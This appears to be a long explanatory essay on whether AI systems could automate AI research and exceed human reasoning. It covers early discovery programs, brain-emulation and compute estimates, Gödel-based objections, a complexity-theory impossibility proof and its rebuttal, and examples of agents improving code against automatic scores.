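# Could AI systems automate AI research, and would they be limited to human-level reasoning?

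## What would count as automating AI research, and as exceeding human reasoning?

Artificial intelligence research is the study of how to build machines that learn, reason and act, and of why successful methods work. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has set a target date of March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Could a machine do all of this work, including the theory? And could such a machine reason better than people do, or only as well?

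An AI system could automate AI research without exceeding human reasoning, or exceed human reasoning in some areas without automating research. A system that did every part of the research about as well as a competent researcher, but no better, would let research run without people while staying at the human level. Another system might find proofs that no mathematician could find but be hopeless at choosing which problem deserves a year of work. It would surpass people at finding proofs without being able to replace them, much as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

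### Early attempts

The idea of automating AI research is almost as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would be "able to converse with each other to sharpen their wits" (quoted in Owen 2024, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design even cleverer machines. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that attempted to automate a small part of research. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that AM started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to study next and what counts as interesting. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that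 every whole number factors into primes in only one way. It then stalled because its heuristics did not suit the new fields it had opened up and it could not invent better ones.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Its best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Designing a single ship means weighing some fifty factors, according to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. People typed in 146 concepts, and the program fought simulated battles and revised its rating of each weapon based on the results. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, under changed rules, again in 1982. But Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own control code always produced bugs, which Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming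 and of how learning works. He also explained that AM had worked by making small edits to definitions written in LISP, a programming language with deep ties to mathematics, so an edited definition was often another sensible piece of mathematics. The same edits applied to heuristics almost always produced nonsense, so Eurisko needed a new language in which small edits to heuristics would be meaningful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), made this role of representation central to their explanation. If they were right, much of the credit for AM's creativity belongs to the people who designed LISP. Nobody ran the follow-up experiments that would have settled the question, and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich later criticised the field for this. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

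### What AI researchers do

Judging whether AI could do all of AI research requires a list of the tasks involved. O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, is too general to help much. Its entry for computer scientists opens with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". The research institute Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

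A project on "sparse" attention can illustrate all six. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word of a text to the others. If every word is compared with every other, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention saves work by making only some of them. Someone must first decide that the idea deserves several months and a share of the computers over competing ideas. In the design phase, researchers choose which comparisons to drop and what experiment would show that the model is no worse without them. To build it, they write the new mechanism into an existing body of code. One of the eight researchers whom Owen interviewed had spent at least a month on variants of this. During the run, someone watches the training for crashes and faulty machines. In the analysis, researchers have to establish whether a bad score is due to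 the idea or only to a mistake in the code. Finally, someone communicates the finding, perhaps in a memo recommending that the next large model use sparse attention.

An AI theorist, human or machine, produces concepts, algorithms, proofs and explanations. Examples are the concept of attention, a new rule for choosing which comparisons matter, a proof that the rule loses little accuracy, and an explanation of why it fails on certain texts. This work falls mostly under design and analysis. Engineering and experiment produce code and measurements, and fall mostly under build and run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 expert workshop, similarly separates the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers, and arranges the work as a ladder that rises from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Its division differs slightly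 from the one between theory and engineering, because deciding how to divide up the computers is a scientist's task but involves hardly any theory.

How researchers divide their time matters for any claim that AI has automated some percentage of research. Owen's interviewees described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, while coding and debugging took up most of their time. AI could therefore take over most of the hours of research and still leave humans to do the planning and hypothesis-forming that determine whether the rest of the work is valuable.

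Sources disagree about what such lists should include. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as part of AI research, whereas Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, leaves out chip design, so a machine could meet the narrower standard without meeting the wider one. Machines also need not work as people do. Epoch AI points out that AI systems with other ways of sharing results may not need summary memos, and that progress might come by routes unlike any current human workflow. The test of automation is therefore whether machines can get from a question to a reliable, reported result, even if they don't do every human task.

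### How current systems are made and used

The systems now doing this work are language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The model is given a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Using logarithms to base two, the penalty is 1 for a word given a probability of one half, and about 10 for a word given one chance in a thousand. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the average penalty. This procedure does not directly reward truth, so where most writers make the same mistake, the model scores better by predicting the mistake.

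In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires scores but no human solution to imitate. The least expensive and most consistent source of scores is a verifier, a program that marks results automatically. Examples include a suite of software tests, a timer, a measurement of the model's prediction error, and a proof checker that confirms each step of a formal argument. Eurisko used simulated battles to score its attempts forty years earlier.

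To do research rather than answer questions, a model has to act, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps. In the sparse-attention project, an agent might edit the code, start a small training run, read the error message, fix the fault and try again until the verifier reports a faster model with no loss of accuracy.

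However, a good score does not guarantee good research. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, separates the score a system optimizes from the true quality of the work, which in practice nobody can compute. A timer and an error measurement can establish that sparse attention helps in a small model, but not whether it will still help in a model a hundred times larger, or whether the line of work was worth starting. Research is open-ended when no score fixed in advance captures its success. Researchers must then rely on judgement in choosing good problems, picking informative experiments, and knowing which results to trust and when to give up. They often call this judgement taste. Akhbari divides it into the ability to propose promising work before any score is available and the ability to score finished work faithfully. A system can have either ability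 without the other, and the remedy depends on which is missing.

### Degrees of automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI progresses from assisting a person who leads the work, to doing large parts of the task under close direction, to completing most of it from a general request while a person corrects it along the way and approves the output.

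Most of this range falls into three broad categories. Under assistance, a person does the research and the machine speeds up parts of it. Under delegation, a person chooses the task and judges the result, and the machine does the work in between. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI said it had achieved by September 2026 is an example of delegation, since the company defined it as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Full automation begins when AI systems run the entire process.

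Companies' own labels can blur that last boundary. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher is to work under human supervision, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that would set its own research questions and conduct experiments with "less human input or supervision", which could still leave a lot of both. A stricter definition requires a system to carry out AI research from choosing a question to reporting a result, without a person doing any of the steps. People could still watch such a system, pay for its computers and switch it off, since none of those is a step in the research. But if the system depends on a manager to choose which of its ideas go ahead, it has not automated the job, however little of the manager's time this takes.

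### Human level, and three ways past it

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans the AI is compared with. The average person cannot do AI research, so the most useful standard, and the usual sense of the term, is matching a skilled specialist. Matching the best specialist is harder, and matching the whole research community is harder still, because a community contains thousands of people who have different hunches and check one another's work. The term is also ambiguous about cost. According to the notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, it may mean doing a task as well as a person at any price, or doing it at a person's price. A machine that did a researcher's work for a hundred times the salary would show that AI can do the work, but it would change very little in practice.

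Exceeding human reasoning can also mean different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter written for the same reading group, compares these to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Speed superiority means thinking the same thoughts in less time. The usual definition, given for instance in Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, starts from the typical human mind. That bar is too low for research, because a typical person sped up a thousandfold could complete five years of doctoral study in under two days and still never have a good idea. The more relevant case is a skilled researcher sped up. Bostrom thought hardware left plenty of room for greater speed, with electronic components some ten million times faster than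 neurons, although a program that needs many more steps than a brain would lose much of that advantage.

Collective superiority comes from having many more thinkers, or organising them better. It helps when the work can be divided into parts. For example, forty agents can test forty variants of sparse attention at once, but they can do little to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group could. That might include matching the group's variety of approaches, since one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

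Quality superiority means having thoughts that people in practice could not have, as people have thoughts that other animals could not. The phrase "in practice" makes quality hard to distinguish from speed. If a proof required ten thousand years of ordinary human reasoning, no person would ever find it, even though a good student may be able to follow each step. A fast machine that produced the proof would look from outside exactly like one capable of better thoughts. On Bostrom's account, any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a machine that was only faster than us might still build one that had better thoughts.

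### What "bounded by human-level reasoning" could mean

People who say AI will be limited to human-level reasoning may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most sweeping claim is that no mind, however built, can reason better than the best people. This claim is about the quality of reasoning, not its speed, since hardly anyone would deny that a machine could do in an hour what takes a person a week. Whether it is true depends on facts about brains, computation and logic, not on how language models are trained.

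A narrower claim is that a system trained on human work cannot do better than the people who produced that work, whatever other kinds of machine might do. AM's failure cannot settle whether this is true of systems that use pretraining or reinforcement learning, because AM had no equivalent of either. Its reliance on the work of LISP's designers does help explain why the claim is appealing.

The remaining claim is that a machine might reason better than people, but people could not tell its best work from clever nonsense. This would limit how people could use the machine, but not its abilities, except where human judges supply the scores for reinforcement learning, in which case the machine could acquire their blind spots. The limit would matter less for formal proofs, which a proof checker can certify even if no person can follow them, than for new concepts, because no program can certify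 that a new concept is the right one.

If no mind can exceed human reasoning, then no system trained on human text can either. The second limit could hold without the first, because other minds might be capable of reasoning that this training can't produce. A single clear case of a system trained on human text reasoning in a way no person could would refute both limits, provided someone could recognise it.

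## Does the existence of human AI researchers show that a machine could do the same work?

The simplest argument that a machine could do AI research is that something already does it:

1. Human beings do AI research.
2. They do it with their brains, which are physical systems.
3. A machine can reproduce what a physical brain does.
4. So a machine can do AI research.

People who hold this view usually make the argument about human intelligence as a whole. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible before people mastered it, and that living brains do the same for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a more careful version in *The Singularity*, where he defines AI as any system at least as intelligent as an average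 human. That bar is too low for research, but his reasoning applies equally to a good researcher's brain.

Humans do AI research, but none of them does it with a brain alone. People with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without training a neural network, because they had no computers, no calculus and no earlier papers to read. A machine that reproduced one researcher's brain would also need an education, a library, a computer and probably colleagues. Machines can have all of these, so needing them makes the project more expensive but no less possible.

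### Emulating a researcher's brain

Chalmers uses an emulation argument to defend the claim that a machine can reproduce what a brain does. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be AI. He concludes that there will be AI unless something, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents people from emulating the brain.

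By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, which is how biologists already think of the heart and the kidneys. Emulating such a system means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. He thinks people could do this because a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all of those in a brain would amount to simulating the brain. That would take an absurd amount of computation, and anyone who tried it would hope that simulating neurons was enough. But the argument only requires that some level of detail is enough. The last step is nearly true by definition, since an emulation behaves about as the original person does.

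Suppose that engineers emulate the brain of someone who designs sparse-attention mechanisms, and connect the emulation to a simulated screen and keyboard. The emulation can do the job if it comes up with designs that are about as good as the original person's, notices about as many bugs and gives up on bad ideas about as quickly. It doesn't have to type exactly what the person would have typed, since the person wouldn't type exactly the same thing on two different days either.

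Some philosophers would say that this emulation might still lack a mind. John Searle and Ned Block have both argued that a system could behave like a person without having one. Chalmers disagrees, but he also avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems reasonable for research, because a proof is just as valid, and a faster training method saves just as much money, whether or not the system that produced it understood it.

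Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought does not consist of applying rules to symbols, and that no computational machine could ever emulate it. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Language models are networks of roughly that kind, so this part of Dreyfus's argument has much less force against them than it had against the programs of the 1970s.

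It is harder to answer someone who denies that the brain is a mechanical system. On the strongest form of dualism, which goes back to Descartes, a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does, and perhaps no machine could copy its contribution. Some step in finding the bug in a training run, for example, would then depend on a process outside physics, and nothing else could do the same work. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that its role is impossible to emulate. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled, and nobody can rule the possibility out by argument alone. But it is a large assumption to make in order to conclude that machines cannot do AI research.

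### Whether the hardware is big enough

The argument would be correct but have no practical use if an emulation needed more computers than could fit on Earth. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to keep performance the same. Another starts with a part of the brain that artificial systems can already partly imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation used for that part to the whole brain. He also used physics to set an upper limit, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain has a limited energy supply.

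Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough for a machine to match the human brain, given the right software. He considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He stressed that these are rough estimates and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so on the central estimate, thirty years of human thought comes to about 10²⁴ operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 500 times as many. Companies rarely publish these figures, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 have probably used several times more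 than Grok 4's.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Operations in thirty years of thought | Thirty-year spans that fit into 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the plausible range) | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (central estimate) | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 |

The comparison looks similar for running a finished system. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in AI training. On the central estimate, one chip therefore matches one brain and the data centre matches 700,000, which is surely more people than work on AI research anywhere. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations per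 second, the data centre has only about 70% of the computing power needed to match one researcher's brain.

So the hardware may well be sufficient already, and if it isn't, a few more years of growth at the same rate would close most of the gap. (Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations takes a little under five years at fivefold a year.) But the computation also has to be organized by the right method. A computer that performed 10²⁴ multiplications at random would learn nothing. If only the amount of arithmetic mattered, Grok 4 should have come out of training with the abilities of a very experienced researcher, and it did not. Either its training used each operation less efficiently than a brain does, or the estimate for the brain is too low.

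There are other reasons to be careful with the thirty-year figure. It covers only running an existing brain, and a newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. An engineer without that structure also needs computation to search for it. Carlsmith points out that training usually takes far more computation than use, and gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to learn how. A machine also needs enough memory, and has to move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that both requirements are met.

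### What evolution shows about the difficulty

Chalmers offers a second argument, meant to show that finding the right software can't be too hard. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight of its own. People have both, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, and much faster. He notes that an opponent could answer that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

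Shulman and Bostrom take this answer seriously and compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Whichever is true, everyone who asks the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, because the planets where it failed have nobody to ask. Someone who interviewed only lottery winners would have the same trouble working out the odds. This observation selection effect makes the fact that evolution produced intelligence here much weaker evidence than it sounds.

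How much weaker depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people, but you have not seen your room number. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Heads and tails are then equally likely until you see your number. If you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms under heads but only one person in a hundred is under tails. Another school adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many people exist. You would then favour tails by a hundred to one before seeing your number, and finding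 yourself in one of the first ten rooms would bring the odds back to even.

The two assumptions give very different answers when applied to evolution. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours a universe in which intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because such a universe contains vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that someone who reasons this way should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the ordinary evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely that it is. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence either way, because all observers have evolved whether intelligence evolves easily or not. We then have to look at how evolution went.

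Some evidence suggests that fairly clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory, tool use and visual communication, and crows and elephants also became clever along their own lines of descent. It would be odd for this to happen in several lineages if it required extraordinary luck. The selection effect doesn't account for these cases, because it only guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors.

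This evidence doesn't cover every step in the evolution of human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons evolved only once on Earth, so that step could have required a great stroke of luck. Getting from a crow's abilities to a person's could have required another. The mechanisms that make an octopus clever also might not scale up to human reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to a chess program, which beats people at chess with methods that are of little use for anything else.

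The timing of human evolution gives a further clue, based on work by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. Imagine that many people each have one hour to pick a row of locks by trial and error, and that some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only of those who succeed. On average, they finish with about as much time left as they took between one hard lock and the next, so if the row has many hard locks, they have very little time left. Similarly, if the evolution of intelligence required a long series of improbable steps, we should expect to have arrived just before the Earth became uninhabitable.

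The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, out of a total of roughly 5.5 billion. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so among planets that complete them while habitable, the share that do so in the first four-fifths of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, which is unremarkable. For a hundred it is about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a handful of hard steps, and the same model makes it very likely that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The model doesn't limit how improbable each step was, though.

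One conceivable way to produce machine intelligence is to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have around 10²⁵ neurons between them. At a thousand operations per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range, for cruder and finer models of a neuron, runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Even the lowest figure is more than ten billion times the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre. Engineers could surely find a more efficient process, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it shaped other things, like immune systems. But nobody knows whether such savings would reduce the computation by a factor of a hundred thousand or of 10²⁵. Machine learning developers avoid rerunning evolution by designing the network themselves and training it on text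 that people have already written.

Even after accounting for the selection effect, there is moderate evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not extraordinarily hard. This is useful because that step probably resembles the engineers' problem more than the origin of the cell does. The selection effect also doesn't weaken the existence argument itself. If evolution needed luck to produce a brain, finding one by blind search would be harder, but copying an existing one would not. Even if human intelligence had arisen on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, we would still be on that planet, with working brains to study.

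### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more technical objection is that mathematicians can do something no computer can. If so, theoretical work would be the part of AI research least likely to be automated.

The objection starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules explicit enough that a program could list all their theorems. Suppose a formal system F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F did prove G, it could also prove that it had proved G, because F can check any particular proof. F would then have proved both G and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is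 true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961 that no machine can do everything a person can. Suppose that some machine could prove everything a certain mathematician can. The machine runs a program, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning for F and see that its Gödel sentence G is true, but the machine cannot prove G. This contradicts the supposition, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that the brain must rely on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

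The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But F is supposed to capture everything this mathematician can prove, including whatever follows from any mistaken assumptions. Nobody could inspect a system that large and tell that it contains no contradiction. Excellent logicians have been wrong about much smaller ones. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic, and in 1902, when the second volume of his work on it was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out a contradiction in it.

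People, like the machine, may therefore be consistent but unable to prove it. They still believe that the ordinary axioms of mathematics are consistent, largely because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. A machine could hold the same belief for the same reason.

Penrose was aware of the difficulty, and in the 1994 version of his argument he concluded that mathematicians don't use any procedure they could *know* to be sound. Even if this is true, they might use a procedure whose soundness they can't establish, or one that sometimes goes wrong. The second possibility seems to fit real mathematicians, who sometimes make mistakes.

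Chalmers also answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks that the brain exploits certain quantum processes, and if it does, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them too. This is a good answer for machines in general, but it helps little with language models, which run on ordinary computers. It also works better against Penrose than against Lucas, who meant his conclusion to cover every machine. For present systems, the relevant answer is the point about consistency, which seems to me to be enough. Very little AI research depends on statements like G in any case. A proof that an approximation to attention loses little accuracy, for example, uses ordinary mathematics, and a machine can use the same axioms as everyone else.

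### Whether learning could find such a machine

A machine that matches a researcher could exist and still be impossible to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) take roughly this position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and hence that a computer could think in principle, but they offer a mathematical proof that nobody can obtain human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. If they are right, the existence argument is sound but has no practical consequences for how companies build AI today.

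Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method that exists or ever will. She can also draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, *b*. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations.

Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard for "human-like". If a person in a given situation might do any of 5 things out of a possible 100, a program that guesses at random will be right 5% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability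 of success meets the same condition.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length in bits. Computer scientists strongly believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems are not tractable. If the number of steps doubled with every added bit, a 300-bit input would require more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

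To show that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a single answer bit. They are promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the answer bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which is true, and no efficient method can do this reliably, even though the two cases are very different.

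If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, someone facing Perfect-vs-Chance could feed it the strings as "situations" and the answer bits as "behaviours", run it many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. The method would eventually produce a program that clearly beats chance if a perfect program exists, and would never do so if none exists. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "decoys", which may look human in casual use but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because an efficient way of making the pieces and joining them would be an efficient way of making the whole.

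Guerzhoy's main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) is that the proof switches between two kinds of data. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave and useless on those strings, in which case no contradiction arises.

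One could avoid the switch by requiring Dr Ingenia's method to work on every such source. The theorem would then be correct, but it would no longer be about human beings. It would show that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographers rely on functions whose output nobody can predict from examples, and a method that failed to learn these functions might still learn everything that people learn.

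Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being human behaviour, so the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness. This is like declaring a particular logic puzzle unsolvable in practice because puzzles of that general type can be very hard.

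The network that learned ImageNet also shows why the source of the data matters. Its designers built in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object is the same object wherever it appears. Such an inductive bias helps a network learn from one kind of data but hinders it on others. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People write grammatical sentences and make legal chess moves, so a learner with a suitable bias can ignore the enormous number of possibilities that break these rules.

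Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow instructions, so perhaps human behaviour includes the output of every algorithm, even those that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have small working memories and need pen and paper for anything complicated. If the data include what they write down, the learner's problem may become much easier. No learner could succeed if the data left out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, but we would learn little about intelligence from that failure. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

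This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI, though Guerzhoy accepts that it does not show the learning problem is easy. Giving Dr Ingenia perfect data was meant to make her problem simpler than the real one, so that the real one would be at least as hard as hers. But the proof also requires success on data far stranger than anything people do, so it does not show that any problem an AI company has to face is at least that hard.

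Children are a further reason to doubt that the problem is intractable. A child learns to behave like the people around her in a few years, from a limited number of examples, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. If no efficient process could learn human-like behaviour from examples, children couldn't either. One objection is that evolution has prepared the child's brain for the task by giving it a helpful inductive bias. Engineers don't know how to write that bias down. The difficulty would then be finding a good starting point, which may be a large or small problem, but no theorem shows that it is insurmountable.

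An AI researcher also doesn't need to be human-like. The theorem is about matching what people do, and van Rooij and colleagues extend it to abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, arguing that these also apply to an unlimited range of situations. Yet a machine could make mistakes no person would make and still find a better way to train a network. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the score depends on whether the program runs faster or the proof is valid, regardless of whether a person would have written it that way.

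### What the argument leaves open

The existence of human AI researchers shows that a machine could do AI research in principle. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that the brain does something no machine could reproduce, and neither dualism nor Gödel's theorem gives much reason to think so. The argument also covers theoretical work, since human theorists use the same kind of brain as everyone else.

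The existence of human AI researchers is much weaker evidence about when a machine will do the same work than about whether one could, and none of the dates below follows from it. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries. I. J. Good had earlier expected a machine far cleverer than people by the year 2000. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

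The argument also doesn't show which method would work or how much it would cost. Someone might emulate a brain, evolve a population of programs or train a network, and evidence that one of these methods fails is only weak evidence against the others. We have to look at what companies' systems can do to learn whether their chosen method is getting closer to automating AI research at a reasonable cost.

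The argument also supports only human-level ability, because it relies on an existing example and nobody can point to a reasoner far better than the best human beings. An accurate emulation of a researcher would be about as good as the researcher. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, making the emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent, though he expects other methods of building AI to allow further improvement. The lack of an example is not evidence that human level is the limit. Similarly, people could learn from watching birds that flight was possible, but not how fast an aircraft would go.

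## How well do AI systems do research when a computer can score the result?

Today's AI systems do research best on problems where a computer can score every attempt, and most of the well-known successes of automated research come from such problems.

### The propose-run-score loop

Nearly all of these systems repeat the same cycle. An agent proposes a change to a program, writes the code and runs it, and a verifier returns a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent builds on the new version; otherwise, it returns to the old version and tries another change. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times with nobody watching, and many agents can run it in parallel.

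Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, gave a system called AiScientist a day and one graphics chip (GPU) to train a program that detects insults in online comments. The score was the chance that the program would rate a random insult as more insulting than a random harmless comment. Over 74 attempts, the best score rose from 0.903 to 0.982, with only 18 attempts setting a new best. AiScientist kept notes on its attempts in shared files. Across a set of similar contests, it won medals 82% of the time with these files and 50% of the time without them.

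The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million adjustable numbers as efficiently as possible. In the contest's optimiser track, contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts those numbers in response to the model's errors) and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to bring the model's average prediction penalty down to 3.28. Using natural logarithms, that penalty corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely words.

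Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment that the AI company published in August 2026, includes the record of an agent running on the model Kimi K3. The agent proposed replacing the standard optimiser, Muon, with one called SOAP. The first run ended with a penalty of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. To find out what was wrong, the agent wrote a much smaller test problem. After 400 steps on that problem, SOAP had removed only 21% of the error, while a basic optimiser had removed more than 99%. The agent then found that SOAP's adjustments pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error fastest. It traced this to running averages that no longer matched the directions SOAP was using, fixed them and repeated the full run. The penalty fell to 3.57, still worse than Muon's, so the agent rejected SOAP.

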